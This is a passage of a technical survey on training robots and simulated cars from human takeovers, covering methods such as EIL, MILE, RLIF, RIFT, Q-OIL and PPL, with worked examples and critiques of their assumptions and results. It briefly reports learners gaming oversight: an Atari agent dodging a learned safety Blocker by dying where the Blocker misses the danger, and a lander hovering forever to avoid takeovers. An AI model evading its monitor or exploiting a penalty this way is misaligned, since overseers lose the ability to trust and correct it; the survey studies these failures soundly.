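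In simulation, EIL needed less human effort and less total driving than HG-DAgger. The researchers also varied the supervisor's threshold in simulation and found that EIL learned best at an intermediate setting. A supervisor who stepped in too readily kept the car from reaching varied states and had to supply more examples, while one who hardly ever stepped in gave EIL too little to learn from.

Like DAgger, EIL has a theoretical guarantee that some policy in the sequence has a loss close to the best achievable. However, the analysis assumes that the learner's part of the episode ends when the supervisor steps in. It covers the learner's driving up to that point and its imitation of the rescue, but not what happens if the learner leaves the acceptable region when nobody is there to take over.

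In the lane example, there would be no constraints at offsets 3 and 4, so the learner's behaviour there would depend on how Q extrapolates. In the small car, Q was a weighted sum of a few features, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle and to the intended path. If Q rises steadily with distance from the path, the learner may well steer back from a distance it has never reached. Reweighting can't extrapolate in this way, and a model can do so correctly only if the unseen states follow the same pattern as the familiar ones.

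### Modelling the decision to step in

EIL's supervisor has a sharp boundary between acceptable and unacceptable. *MILE* makes the decision a matter of probability. Its supervisor considers what they would do, predicts what the robot will do, and tends to step in if their own action is better by enough to justify the effort:

$$P(\text{takeover} \mid s) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_S}\Big[\Phi\big(\mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \hat\pi}[\ln \pi_S(a \mid s) - \ln \pi_S(a' \mid s)] - c\big)\Big]$$

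Here π_S is the supervisor's policy, π̂ is the supervisor's mental model of the robot, and c is the effort of taking over, which acts as the threshold. Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a normal distribution, which maps any number to a probability. A model of this form is called a *probit*. MILE uses the log-probabilities in place of values because it assumes that supervisors choose better actions more often.

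Suppose the supervisor's action is better by 2. With c = 1, the probability of a takeover is Φ(1), or 84%. If the advantage is 0.5, the probability is 31%.

MILE trains two neural networks together, one for the mental model and one for π_S, which becomes the robot's new policy. The loss is

$$J = \lambda J_1 + (1-\lambda) J_2$$

J₂ is the ordinary loss for imitating the supervisor's actions during takeovers. J₁ is a loss that measures how well the model predicts, at every step, whether a takeover happened. If the supervisor did not intervene at a step, J₁ is 1.84 when the model gave a takeover an 84% chance and 0.37 when it gave a 31% chance. Training can reduce J₁ by making the policy favour what the robot was expected to do, so the supervisor's inaction becomes evidence about which actions are good.

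On four simulated tasks, MILE had the best or joint best results after a single round of training on 5 to 15 episodes. On two of the tasks, the researchers also ran many rounds of one episode each. After ten rounds, MILE had matched the success rate of the expert that made the corrections, and it later exceeded that rate. But the simulated supervisor used MILE's own formula to decide when to step in. The experiments therefore show how well the method works when its model of the supervisor is correct, and they may favour it over methods built on other assumptions.

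The tests with people are more informative. A real robot arm had to push an eight-sided block through a matching hole, which its starting policy couldn't do. MILE reached 80% success after four rounds of three episodes each, while HG-DAgger, IWR and Sirius improved little. In a study with ten participants, MILE's model also predicted takeovers better than a neural network trained on earlier rounds, and better than always predicting no takeover. Always predicting no takeover is a weak baseline, though it would have been right at 60–70% of steps.

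MILE's weak point is the threshold c, which the researchers set separately for each task instead of learning it from the data. Suppose the supervisor's real threshold is 3 and the model assumes 1. When the supervisor's action is better by 2, they step in only 16% of the time. The model predicts that rate only when the robot's action is just as good as the supervisor's, since Φ(0 − 1) is also 16%. If the assumed threshold is too low, the model therefore underestimates how much better the supervisor's action is, and if it is too high, the model overestimates it. The imitation loss J₂ limits this error in states with takeovers, but not in states without any.

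### The same problem in statistics

When records are incomplete for a reason, it matters whether the data include that reason. In the lane example, whether a step has a label from the supervisor depends only on the offset, which the system records. If the reason is instead something unrecorded that also affects the missing value, statisticians call the data *missing not at random*.

This can easily happen with takeovers, because people see things that sensors don't detect. Suppose that in states the car's sensors can't tell apart, the right braking force is 2 on a dry road and 6 on a wet one, and the road is wet 20% of the time. The supervisor takes over in 90% of the wet cases and 10% of the dry ones. The average correct force is 2.8, but the average in the takeover data is about 4.8. A car that clones the takeovers will brake too hard on average, even though every label was correct.

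The best-known remedy is the economist James Heckman's correction from the 1970s. Its standard example is wages, which researchers can observe only for people who have jobs. Applied to takeovers, it would model the supervisor's action as a prediction f(x) from the recorded features x, plus an unexplained part. It would also use a probit in which a takeover has probability Φ(m(x)). If the unexplained parts of the action and of the decision to step in are jointly normal, then

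$$\mathbb{E}[a \mid x, \text{takeover}] = f(x) + \rho\sigma\,\frac{\varphi(m)}{\Phi(m)}$$

where φ is the normal density, σ is the spread of the unexplained part of the action, and ρ is its correlation with the unexplained part of the decision. The last term is the bias. Once the probit has estimated m, the correction separates this term from f(x). When a takeover has a 50% chance, the ratio φ/Φ is 0.80. When it has a 7% chance, the ratio is about 1.9. Rare takeovers therefore need the largest corrections, because something unusual must have prompted them.

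How well the correction works depends on how accurately the model predicts when the supervisor will take over. If the model gives a 50% chance of a takeover where the true chance is 7%, the correction removes less than half of the bias. The correction is also much more reliable when it uses a variable that affects whether the supervisor steps in but not what the right action is. Researchers could create such a variable, for example, by reminding supervisors at random times to pay attention.

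The available gate models are open to doubt. MILE's gate compares the supervisor's action with the robot's expected action in the current state. It is therefore closer to the action-quality gate in *Q-OIL* than to the progress gate, under which the training methods ranked in the same order as with human supervisors. MILE acknowledges that its model leaves out how people judge a situation over time, such as by waiting to see whether the robot gets into trouble it can recover from, and that it assumes supervisors can predict the robot accurately.

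Even with a perfect gate model, Heckman's correction would not work for states that never occurred. Researchers who study wages usually know the age and education of people without jobs, so only the wage is missing. The takeover record is similar at offsets 0 and 1, where it includes the state but not the supervisor's action. At offsets 3 and 4, the states never occurred, so there are no records for the correction to complete.

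### What can a learner infer from an inattentive supervisor?

When a supervisor does nothing, they may approve, or they may not be looking. Suppose that 20% of the learner's actions in some kind of state are bad, and that a supervisor who is watching stops all the bad ones and no others. If the supervisor watches a share q of the time, then after one action that nobody stopped,

$$P(\text{bad} \mid \text{no takeover}) = \frac{0.2\,(1-q)}{0.2\,(1-q) + 0.8}$$

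This is zero if the supervisor always watches, about 5% if they watch 80% of the time, and 11% if they watch half the time. If they never watch, it stays at 20%, so the learner has learned nothing.

Repetition helps if the supervisor's lapses are independent. If a supervisor who watches 80% of the time lets the same action pass repeatedly, the chance that it is bad falls from about 5% after the first time to about 0.2% after the third. Suppose instead that there is a 20% chance that the supervisor can't see this kind of hazard at all, and that they otherwise catch it every time. The chance that the action is bad then stays at about 5%, whether it has passed once or a thousand times. A learner that assumes independent lapses will nevertheless become almost certain that the action is safe.

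Average attention can also be misleading about particular states. The supervisor who overlooks one arrival in five at offset 2, and doesn't step in later in that drift, catches 80% of arrivals. But the car reaches offset 3 only in the drifts they missed. Every autonomous step at offsets 3 and 4 therefore comes from a time when they weren't going to act, so the lack of a takeover there is no evidence of approval.

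All the methods in this section would learn the wrong thing from those steps. IWR and Sirius would clone them, including the outward drifts. EIL would count an outward drift from offset 4 as acceptable, even though it ends in a crash, unless the system recorded the crash as a failure. MILE would predict a lower chance of a takeover there, and so tend to rate the robot's behaviour more highly. Importance weighting would make matters worse for a learner that clones the autonomous data, because overlap now holds and the uncorrected actions at offsets 3 and 4 get five times the weight of those at the other offsets.

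Spencer and colleagues tested an unreliable supervisor in a simulated racing game. The program supervising the car often scored similar-looking states very differently, so it let some bad states pass and intervened in some good ones. EIL and HG-DAgger both learned quickly at first and then stopped improving. HG-DAgger discards the autonomous data, so treating the supervisor's inaction as approval can't explain why it stopped improving. Inconsistent timing of interventions or poor corrections must have limited it in some other way.

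## What happens when a learner is trained to avoid takeovers?

A learner that perfectly copies what the supervisor does in every takeover may still need the supervisor to take over all the time, like the car that always turned left in the EIL example. Other methods penalise the learner for each takeover, so that it looks for behaviour that doesn't lead to one.

Training a learner to avoid takeovers requires only data on when they happen, so clumsy corrections do less harm. The supervisor's threshold has a larger effect on what is learned, because the timing of takeovers depends on it.

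### Blocking and penalising

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried penalties in three Atari games. A person watched the learner play in slow motion and blocked any action that was about to cause a "catastrophe", which in Pong meant moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen. The game received a safe action instead, and the learner received a penalty. After about four and a half hours, the person was replaced by the Blocker, a neural network trained on the person's decisions.

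With the Blocker in place, the learners caused no catastrophes in Pong or Space Invaders. The researchers also tested the penalty alone, by letting the learner's actions go ahead after the period of human oversight. In Pong, the learner never stopped causing catastrophes, even though the penalty was larger than anything it could gain in a whole game, but it caused far fewer than a learner with no oversight.

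In Pong, the learner seems to have kept attempting catastrophes because of forgetting. Once a learner avoids catastrophes, it gets no new examples of them, and further training can overwrite what it learned. Even after the policy had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action ranged from one in a billion to 0.3. The blocked learner still attempted a catastrophe about once in 80 episodes, but this fell to about once in 330 when further learning was switched off.

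The Blocker had a different weakness. In Road Runner, the learner could score more by dying at the right moment and replaying the first level. When the Blocker prevented the usual way of dying, the learner instead waited for its pursuer in the top right corner of the screen, where the Blocker apparently did not recognise the danger. Correcting mistakes in the training labels reduced deaths from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

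Saunders and colleagues also estimated how much human time their scheme needs:

$$\text{time} = \text{seconds per observation} \times \text{observations per catastrophe} \times \text{catastrophes needed}$$

For Pong this was 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. Once the learner had become good at avoiding catastrophes, it attempted one only about every 100,000 observations, so collecting 120 examples from it would take about 110 days.

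### Takeovers as the only reward

The Atari learners had a game score to maximise as well as penalties to avoid. *RLIF* removes the score. The learner receives −1 for the step just before a takeover and 0 for every other step, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains it on these rewards. The supervisor's actions go into the data as experience, but the learner is not required to copy them. *UniIntervene++* (2026) contrasts this with HIL-SERL, a system that also stores the supervisor's corrections with its demonstrations.

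In the lane example with takeovers at offset 2, the penalty falls on the drift from offset 1 to offset 2. A learner that responds perfectly to the penalty never steers to offset 2 again, so it needs the missing data about offsets 3 and 4 only if something else, such as a gust of wind, pushes it there.

#### What RLIF assumes about the supervisor

The takeover has to be a sign of a bad action. RLIF's model of the supervisor, mentioned earlier as a gate based on action quality, is

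$$P(\text{takeover} \mid s) = \begin{cases} \beta, & Q^{\text{ref}}(s,\pi_S(s)) > Q^{\text{ref}}(s,\pi_L(s)) + \delta \\ 1-\beta, & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where π_S(s) and π_L(s) are the actions that the supervisor and the learner would choose. Q^ref is the value function of a reference policy, and represents the supervisor's judgement. It can be much better than the supervisor's own skill, since people can often spot a mistake that they couldn't have corrected well. The threshold is δ. With β = 0.95, the supervisor lets 5% of the bad actions pass and interrupts 5% of the acceptable ones.

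RLIF's guarantee limits how far the learner can fall short of the best possible policy:

$$V^* - V^{\text{RLIF}} \le \min\{V^* - V^{\text{ref}},\; V^* - V^{S}\} + \frac{\delta\,\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

Here V^ref and V^S are the values of the reference policy and the supervisor's policy, γ is the discount per step, and ε measures how often the learner's action differs from theirs. The corresponding bound for DAgger has only V* − V^S in place of the minimum.

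Suppose the supervisor's policy is 30 points worse than the best policy and the reference policy is 5 points worse, with γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.2. If δ = 0.1, the last term is 2, so the bound is 7 for RLIF and 32 for DAgger. If δ = 2, the last term is 40, and the bounds rise to 45 and 70. A tolerant supervisor can therefore make the guarantee nearly useless. RLIF's bound is never larger than DAgger's, but its actual loss could still be larger.

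The proof also uses a stricter gate than the formula above. It assumes that a takeover becomes likely whenever the learner falls too far short of either the reference policy or the supervisor's policy, as measured by that policy's own values. Under the formula's gate, a supervisor who would have made the same mistake as the learner has no reason to step in.

#### How well it worked

On a simulated two-legged walker, where 100 is a strong reference score, RLIF scored 103 with a supervisor whose own policy scored about 20. HG-DAgger, which copied the same supervisor, scored 12. When takeovers came at random times, RLIF averaged 19, so most of its success depended on well-timed takeovers.

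The researchers then kept the supervisor's policy the same and made its judgement worse. RLIF's score fell from 103 to 34 when the supervisor used a value function learned from the data of a policy at the 10% level. The best results therefore came from an unusual supervisor with very little skill and excellent judgement.

The real-robot tests are more reassuring. With a person supervising, RLIF inserted a peg in all 20 trials after six rounds, or about 20 minutes, and unfolded a cloth in 95% of trials after seven rounds. When RLIF failed with the human supervisors in *Q-OIL*, it was limited to 8,000 or 12,000 steps, depending on the task.

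### Many ways to avoid a takeover

A lunar lander trained to avoid takeovers can learn never to land. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* demonstrates this with a gate that takes over when the spacecraft is close to the ground and descending too fast. RLIF, which penalizes takeovers, learned to avoid them by staying away from the ground. It had no incentive to land, because a successful landing and an endless hover both earn zero.

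Much of the paper uses a gate based on value instead:

$$g(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1, & Q^*(s,\pi^*(s)) - Q^*(s,a) > B \\ 0, & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where π* is the best policy, Q* is its value function and B is the loss of value that the supervisor tolerates. (This B has nothing to do with the threshold in EIL.) When B is close to zero, almost any inferior action leads to a takeover, and a learner that avoids takeovers has to act nearly optimally. When B is large, many poor policies avoid takeovers too.

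#### Why these policies form a face

Any way of behaving can be described by a list of numbers d(s, a), each giving the share of time spent in state s taking action a. The paper gives later steps less weight in these shares. Any weighted average of two possible lists is also a possible list. The possible lists form a *polytope*, a solid with flat sides and no dents, usually in far more than three dimensions.

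The takeover rate is a weighted sum of the numbers in the list, so it changes at a constant rate along any straight line through the solid, as height does. If we treat the takeover rate as height, the policies with the fewest takeovers are the solid's lowest points. These points form a corner, an edge or a whole side, like the part of a flat-sided solid that touches the table it rests on. Each of these is called a *face*.

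In symbols, let 𝒟 be the set of all possible lists. Then

$$I(d) = \sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\,g(s,a), \qquad \mathcal{D}_{\min} = \arg\min_{d \in \mathcal{D}} I(d)$$

where I(d) is the takeover rate. Suppose some policy avoids takeovers completely, so that the minimum is zero. A mixture of two takeover-free behaviours is then takeover-free as well. The reverse also holds: if a mixture has no takeovers, neither behaviour in it can have any, because takeover rates are never negative. These two properties make 𝒟_min a face.

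The face shrinks to a single point if the gate rejects everything except the best action in each state, but nearly every policy may remain if the gate rejects only one action in one state. A takeover-free policy must also avoid some actions that the gate accepts, because they lead to a state where a takeover is unavoidable. For example, a lander that falls freely from high up may pass the gate at first and then be unable to slow down in time.

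#### How informative is a gate?

The paper measures how much the gate leaves undecided by comparing the best and worst behaviours on the face:

$$\sup_{d,\,d' \in \mathcal{D}_{\min}} \sum_{s,a} \big(d(s,a) - d'(s,a)\big)\, r^*(s,a)$$

where r* is the true reward, which the learner never sees. A small value means that the gate is informative, since any policy that avoids takeovers will do the task about equally well.

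The lane example shows the effect of the threshold. Suppose the learner can choose at every offset whether to drift outward or return to 0, and the true reward at each step is minus the offset. The best policy stays at 0. The worst takeover-free policy drifts as far as it can without a takeover, returns, and starts again. If we ignore discounting, the difference in reward per step is:

| Takeover at offset | Worst takeover-free cycle | Average reward lost per step |
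|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0, 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0, 1, 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1.5 |

A supervisor who waits to take over lets the learner visit more of the states it would reach alone, which was an advantage earlier. But waiting also makes the takeover penalty less informative.

No rule for choosing among the policies that avoid takeovers works for every task. If at least two behaviours avoid takeovers, then whichever one is chosen, some reward would make the other better, so the learner needs another source of information to choose between them.

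### Staying close to a prior policy

RIFT (Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning), the paper's remedy, gets that information from the policy that the learner started with. This *prior policy*, π_0, might come from behaviour cloning. RIFT looks for a policy π that maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Big(-g(s_t,a_t) - \omega\, D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot \mid s_t)\big]\Big)\right]$$

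The first term is the takeover penalty. In the second, D_KL measures how much the new policy's action probabilities differ from the prior's, and ω sets how large the penalty for differing is. If the prior policy usually heads for the landing site, hovering receives a large penalty even though it causes no takeovers.

For the lander, the researchers used an approximation in which the penalty is 0.2 times the squared distance from the prior's action, with each control on a scale from −1 to 1. Changing one control by 0.5 adds a penalty of 0.05 per step. A takeover adds a penalty of 1, equal to 20 such steps, so the learner can reduce its total penalty by departing from the prior briefly to prevent one.

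Two theoretical results support this choice. First, as ω approaches zero, RIFT selects among the takeover-free policies as if the prior's log-probability, log π_0(a | s), were the reward. By the same analysis, RLIF, whose algorithm also favours varied actions, selects among them as if the reward were zero. Second, for any positive ω, the best policy under RIFT's objective has a lower takeover rate than the prior, unless the prior's rate is already as low as possible. These results describe exact solutions, which training only approximates.

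In these experiments, the supervisor stops the episode but never demonstrates a correction. If the algorithm treats the stop as the natural end of the task, it assigns no value beyond that point. In a test with the takeover penalty set to zero, this alone taught the lander to avoid stops above all else, and its success rate collapsed. RIFT therefore still estimates the value of the next state after a stop.

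#### Results with tolerant, late and unreliable gates

The RIFT experiments used a simulated lander, running robot and two-legged walker, with B set to 1, 3 and 5 for the lander. RLIF did well with informative gates and worse as B increased, while RIFT consistently improved on the prior. RIFT's advantage over RLIF was largest when the gate was tolerant and the prior was good, as the theory predicts.

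The table lists selected success rates for gates that respond late or make mistakes. The delay and error tests were separate, so RLIF's starting figures differ slightly.

| Gate | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 62% | 99% |
| Delay of 8 steps | 27% | 100% |
| Delay of 32 steps | 1% | 99% |
| No random errors | 66% | 99% |
| Misses 80% of the steps that should trigger a stop | 31% | 99% |
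| Misses 99% of them | 20% | 95% |
| False alarm in 80% of episodes | 47% | 92% |
| False alarm in 99% of episodes | 59% | 61% |

Delay in the supervisor's reaction hurts RLIF because the method penalises whatever the learner was doing when the supervisor reacted, which may have been harmless. RIFT has the same problem, but the prior still steers the learner towards landing.

False alarms hurt RIFT more than misses do. A miss only makes the average penalty smaller, whereas a false alarm ends the episode, so the data include nothing that would have come later. The researchers describe RIFT's advantage as statistically significant even with frequent false alarms, but that can't be true for the last row, where the 95% margins are 24 points for RLIF and 17 for RIFT.

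The misses are also less serious than they look, because each dangerous step is a separate chance to catch the lander. A gate that misses 80% of dangerous steps still catches the lander within five of them about two times in three. The test doesn't cover hazards that the supervisor can never see.

RIFT also has trouble with dangers that the gate ignores. With a gate that monitored only the lander's horizontal movement, RIFT's failures were crashes into the ground. But RIFT sometimes went beyond the prior. When the gate interrupted even expert landings for descending too fast, RIFT learned to descend more slowly than the expert and to circle back for a second attempt if the first failed.

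#### When the prior doesn't help

The researchers also trained a prior from scratch using only the takeover penalty, expecting RIFT to fail with it. This prior landed successfully almost half the time, but it contained no information about the task beyond what the gate already provided. RIFT barely changed its success rate.

The quality of the prior therefore matters a lot. The main experiments used priors cloned from an optimal policy, at various levels of ability. A prior cloned from hesitant or one-sided demonstrations could lead the learner into bad habits wherever the gate allows them.

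The study had no human subjects. The researchers argue that simulation allows precise control over the gate, which is reasonable for testing a theory about gates. But the value-gap gate resembles the action-quality gate that matched people poorly in *Q-OIL*. Training also took 2.5 million steps, which would be almost 70 hours of supervision at 10 steps per second, the speed of RLIF's real robot.

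### Rewarding the takeover instead

*Q-OIL* starts from the same record as RLIF but uses a bonus instead of a penalty. Every action the supervisor takes during a takeover earns a small bonus, b, on top of the reward for completing the task. The bonus is meant to make the learner try the kinds of action the supervisor chose, and the task reward then determines whether they were good. The two ideas don't strictly conflict, because RLIF penalizes the action before the takeover and Q-OIL rewards the actions during it.

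The danger is that the bonus can also reward the mistake. A *critic* is the part of a reinforcement learning system that estimates Q. It normally does this by adding the immediate reward to the discounted value of what comes next:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\, Q(s',a')$$

where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the learner would take there. If good things follow an action, some of their value passes back to it.

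Suppose a secure grasp would let a robot finish its task 100 steps later. With a reward of 1 for finishing and γ = 0.99, the grasp is worth 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. A slip leads to a 20-step takeover and delays the finish by 20 steps, so it should be worth only 0.30. Now suppose each step of the takeover also earns a bonus of 0.025, the size used in most of Q-OIL's experiments. Once the learner favours the supervisor's actions after a slip, an ordinary critic can pass all 20 bonuses back to the slip. They add about 0.45 after discounting, so the slip appears to be worth 0.75, twice as much as the secure grasp.

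Q-OIL prevents this with two critics:

$$Q_{\text{task}}(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\, Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')$$

$$Q_{\text{opt}}(s,a) \leftarrow r + b\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{takeover}\} + \gamma\, Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')$$

The task critic is trained without the bonus. The optimistic critic adds the bonus for the current action but takes all future value from the task critic, so the bonus does not affect the values of earlier steps. In the example, the slip is again worth 0.30. The supervisor's first action after the slip is worth about 0.33, of which 0.025 is the bonus.

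The policy learns from the optimistic critic. It also has a weak incentive to imitate the supervisor's actions directly, which guides it somewhat early in training without forcing it to copy every correction.

The researchers illustrated the problem on a 20 × 20 grid, where a learner had to reach a goal with help from an imperfect supervisor. With one critic, the bonus spread to every square the learner had visited and the resulting policy got stuck, but with two critics the values rose towards the goal and the learner reached it. In simulated robot tasks, two critics gave stable results for bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, while a single critic did worse as the bonus increased.

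#### Does the bonus fade?

The researchers expect the bonus to fade on its own, because takeovers become a smaller part of the data as the learner improves. If takeovers make up 20% of the first 1,000 steps and none of the next 9,000, their share falls to 2%. But the old takeovers stay in the data, and the optimistic critic can keep overvaluing those actions until the learner has tried them, or similar ones, without help.

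How quickly the bonus fades also depends on the supervisor. Someone who takes over at the slightest doubt will give bonuses for longer than someone more tolerant, even if the learner is equally good. The harm should be limited, since the bonus applies to one action at a time and doesn't enter the task critic.

### Q-OIL on real robots

The clearest robot results come from two tasks for a two-armed robot with a pretrained vision-language-action model. The researchers kept that model fixed and trained a second policy to make small adjustments to its actions. They compared Q-OIL with a method that used the same task reward and imitation of takeovers, but no bonus.

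| Task | Test episodes | Success without bonus | Success with Q-OIL | Time under takeover without bonus | Time under takeover with Q-OIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a bottle in a backpack's side pocket | 30 | 0% | 50% | 25.2% | 18.1% |
| Pouring coffee beans from a test tube | 10 | 30% | 70% | 23.8% | 10.7% |

Both methods learned the first part of each task, picking up the bottle or handing over the tube. They differed in the harder second part. The researchers suggest that the bonus made the robot explore near the supervisor's corrections, for instance when stretching the pocket open.

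The backpack result is too large to be due to chance in the test episodes, but the coffee result, three successes against seven, easily could be. Neither result shows how much the outcome would vary if the researchers repeated the training with the same supervisor or a different one.

The backpack runs included 36 takeovers without the bonus and 17 with it. If the runs were about equally long, the average takeover lasted about 50% longer with Q-OIL, so the drop in takeovers alone would overstate how much effort the supervisor saved.

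On three tasks with a single robot arm (dropping a pen in a bowl, unbuttoning a shirt and inserting a peg), Q-OIL's success rates were 10–50% higher than those of the other methods, with almost 30% less human effort. One person supervised all of this training.

All these experiments gave the learner a reward for completing the task, which RLIF and RIFT do not need. Somebody has to mark each success or build a detector for it, such as the classifier the researchers trained for the pen. But the reward gives the learner information that takeovers alone can't provide. For example, a lander that hovered forever would avoid every penalty but never collect the reward for landing.

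## Can preferences be extended to states the takeover prevented?

Weights, penalties and bonuses apply only to recorded steps. The lane example has none at offsets 3 and 4, because the supervisor always took over at offset 2. Predictive Preference Learning (PPL), which Cai and colleagues introduced, fills in such states by predicting where the learner's action would have led. It then trains the learner to prefer the supervisor's action there too.

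### How PPL works

In the driving version, ten steps last one second. The method runs as follows:

1. At the start of each second, the learner proposes an action. A prediction model calculates where the car would go if it repeated that action for ten steps, and the screen shows the path as a line of dots.
2. The supervisor looks at the path and decides whether to take over during the next ten steps.
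3. At each step of a takeover, the system stores the state and the supervisor's action, as HG-DAgger does.
4. The learner also proposes an action at each of these steps, which has no effect on the car. The system predicts where repeating that action would lead over the next L steps, where L is the preference horizon.
5. The system stores a preference for the supervisor's action over the learner's at the current state and at each of the L predicted states.
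6. The learner trains on both datasets as the drive continues.

With L = 4, the setting for driving, a ten-step takeover produces ten examples to clone and 50 preference pairs. Forty of those pairs are at states the car never reached during the takeover. By contrast, PHIL, the method that Jiang and colleagues tested, builds pairs only at states the robot visited.

The prediction model can be the driving simulator, run a few steps ahead. It can also be a few equations for how a car steers, with all other vehicles assumed stationary.

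The preview also affects which states are recorded. A supervisor who can see the next second of driving will probably take over sooner, as if the takeover point in the lane example had moved from offset 2 to offset 1. The real data then contains fewer dangerous states, so PPL causes some of the missing data that its predictions replace.

### Actions chosen for a different state

Both actions in a pair come from the current state, even when PPL attaches the pair to a predicted state. Suppose a car is drifting towards the kerb. The supervisor steers 5 degrees left, and the learner proposes 5 degrees right. Four steps of the learner's steering would bring a wheel almost to the kerb, where the supervisor might steer 15 degrees left or brake. PPL still stores "5 degrees left is better than 5 degrees right" for that predicted state.

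In this case the ranking is correct, even though the preferred action is no longer a good one. But if the road bent sharply right within those four steps, the ranking could be wrong.

Cloning the supervisor's action at a predicted state would require that action to be right for the state. PPL only ranks it above the learner's action, so it needs the weaker assumption that the supervisor's action is better.

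### The two-part loss

The learner's training loss adds a preference term and a cloning term:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a^+,a^-)}\big[\ln \sigma\big(\beta \ln \pi_L(a^+ \mid s) - \beta \ln \pi_L(a^- \mid s)\big)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a_S)}\big[\ln \pi_L(a_S \mid s)\big]$$

In the first term, a⁺ is the supervisor's action, a⁻ is the learner's, and the average is over all preference pairs. In the second term, a_S is the supervisor's action, and the average is over only the real states recorded during takeovers. σ and β have the same roles as in PHIL's loss.

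With β = 0.1, the value used in the experiments, a pair contributes 0.69 to the loss if both actions are equally likely under the policy. It contributes 0.58 if the supervisor's action is ten times as likely as the other action, and 0.81 if it is a tenth as likely.

As with PHIL, the preference term alone can't make the supervisor's action likely, because it depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. That term is the same whether they are 50% and 5% or 0.1% and 0.01%. The cloning term makes the supervisor's action likely at the real takeover states.

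### The performance bound

Cai and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the learner's expected total reward, J(π_L), can fall below the supervisor's:

$$J(\pi_S) - J(\pi_L) \le \frac{U}{1-\gamma}\left(\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon + 4(\beta M + \ln 2)\,\delta_{\text{pref}}}{2\beta} + \frac{\beta M^2}{8}} \;+\; 2\,\delta_{\text{dist}}\right)$$

U is the most that the choice of action in a single state can matter, measured by the supervisor's value function. M limits how much more likely either policy can make one action than another, and γ is the discount per step. The bound contains three kinds of error:

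- *Distribution shift*, δ_dist, is the total variation distance between the states the learner visits alone and the states in the preference pairs.
- *Label error*, δ_pref, measures how much the stored pairs differ from the pairs that would result if the supervisor and the learner both chose their actions at the state in question.
- *Optimisation error*, ε, is the learner's preference loss minus the loss that the supervisor's own policy would have on the same pairs.

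A longer preference horizon should reduce the distribution shift, because the pairs include more of the states that the learner would reach without supervision. It should also increase the label error, because the borrowed actions come from a more distant state. The best horizon balances these two effects.

#### Testing the claim on the lane example

With takeovers at offset 2, a horizon of two steps reduces the distance between the preference pairs and the learner's own distribution from 27/31 to 24/31. Most of that reduction comes from the first step, which brings the distance to 25/31. A third step doesn't help, because the next predicted event is the crash.

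The learner spends the remaining 24/31 of its time at offsets 0 and 1 when it drives alone. Predictions that run forward from a dangerous state never return to these safe offsets.

The next table gives the distances for every takeover point. As before, it leaves out takeovers in which the learner was about to return to the centre anyway.

| Takeover at offset | L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 2 | L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
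| 1 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Prediction helps most when the supervisor takes over early, because more of the drift remains to be predicted. This suits PPL, whose preview encourages early takeovers.

A smaller distance isn't always an improvement, though. The table leaves out pairs that compare an action with itself, but PPL's algorithm would store them. With takeovers at offset 2 and L = 2, including them would add many pairs at offset 0 and reduce the distance from 0.77 to 0.44 without teaching the learner anything.

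The label error can also overstate how wrong the preferences are. At offset 3, the learner would return to the centre by itself half the time, but the pairs that compare different actions always show it drifting outward. By definition, this is a label error of 1/2, even though every one of those pairs ranks its two actions correctly.

#### How much does the bound promise?

The bound adds little information numerically. A policy that loses at most U at each step can't lose more than U/(1 − γ) in total, however it was trained. The bound therefore improves on this limit only if the expression in the large brackets is below 1. That requires a distribution shift below 1/2, and no entry in the table is that low.

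The label error must also be small. With β = 0.1 and no optimisation error, a label error of about 7% is enough to bring the square root to 1.

Continuous states cause a more basic problem, which Cai and colleagues do not discuss. In their driving task, a state is a list of 259 numbers describing what the car senses. A dataset contains finitely many such lists, and a continuous distribution gives any finite set of points zero probability. The total variation distance between the dataset's distribution and a continuous one is therefore 1, however long the preference horizon is. The bound can be informative only if the states are discrete, or if somebody first groups or smooths them so that nearly identical states count as the same.

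So the theorem is better read as an argument about the trade-off in choosing a horizon than as a guarantee for a car. Experiments are needed to show whether that trade-off matters in practice.

### The driving experiment with people

Five university students supervised cars in MetaDrive, a driving simulator in which the learner has to reach a destination through heavy traffic. All had driving licences and video game experience, and they practised until they had completed ten successful runs in a row. They were told to intervene only when the predicted path looked unsafe, illegal or different from what they wanted.

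After 10,000 steps of training, the PPL learner reached its destination in 76% of test drives without supervision. The next best method, by Peng and colleagues, treats the lack of a takeover as approval and reached 46%. IWR reached 23% and EIL only 1%. People had control for 29% of the steps with PPL and 49% with Peng and colleagues' method. A PPL run took about 12 minutes.

The 30-point gap is large compared with the reported standard deviations of 7 and 8 points, but a study of five participants provides little evidence of how the method would work for people who drive or supervise differently.

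Cai and colleagues do not state whether people also saw the preview of the predicted path when they supervised the other methods. If they didn't, some of PPL's advantage could come from better-timed takeovers.

In the experiments with simulated supervisors, every method used the same rule, based on the same ten-step forecast. PPL succeeded in 81% of test drives after 10,000 steps, compared with 56% for Peng and colleagues' method. This gap is nearly as large as the one with human supervisors, so the preview is probably not the main reason for PPL's higher success rate.

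The saving in human effort is less certain. With human supervisors, PPL needed about 41% fewer supervised steps than Peng and colleagues' method, but the reduction was 28% with simulated supervisors and the same forecast for both methods.

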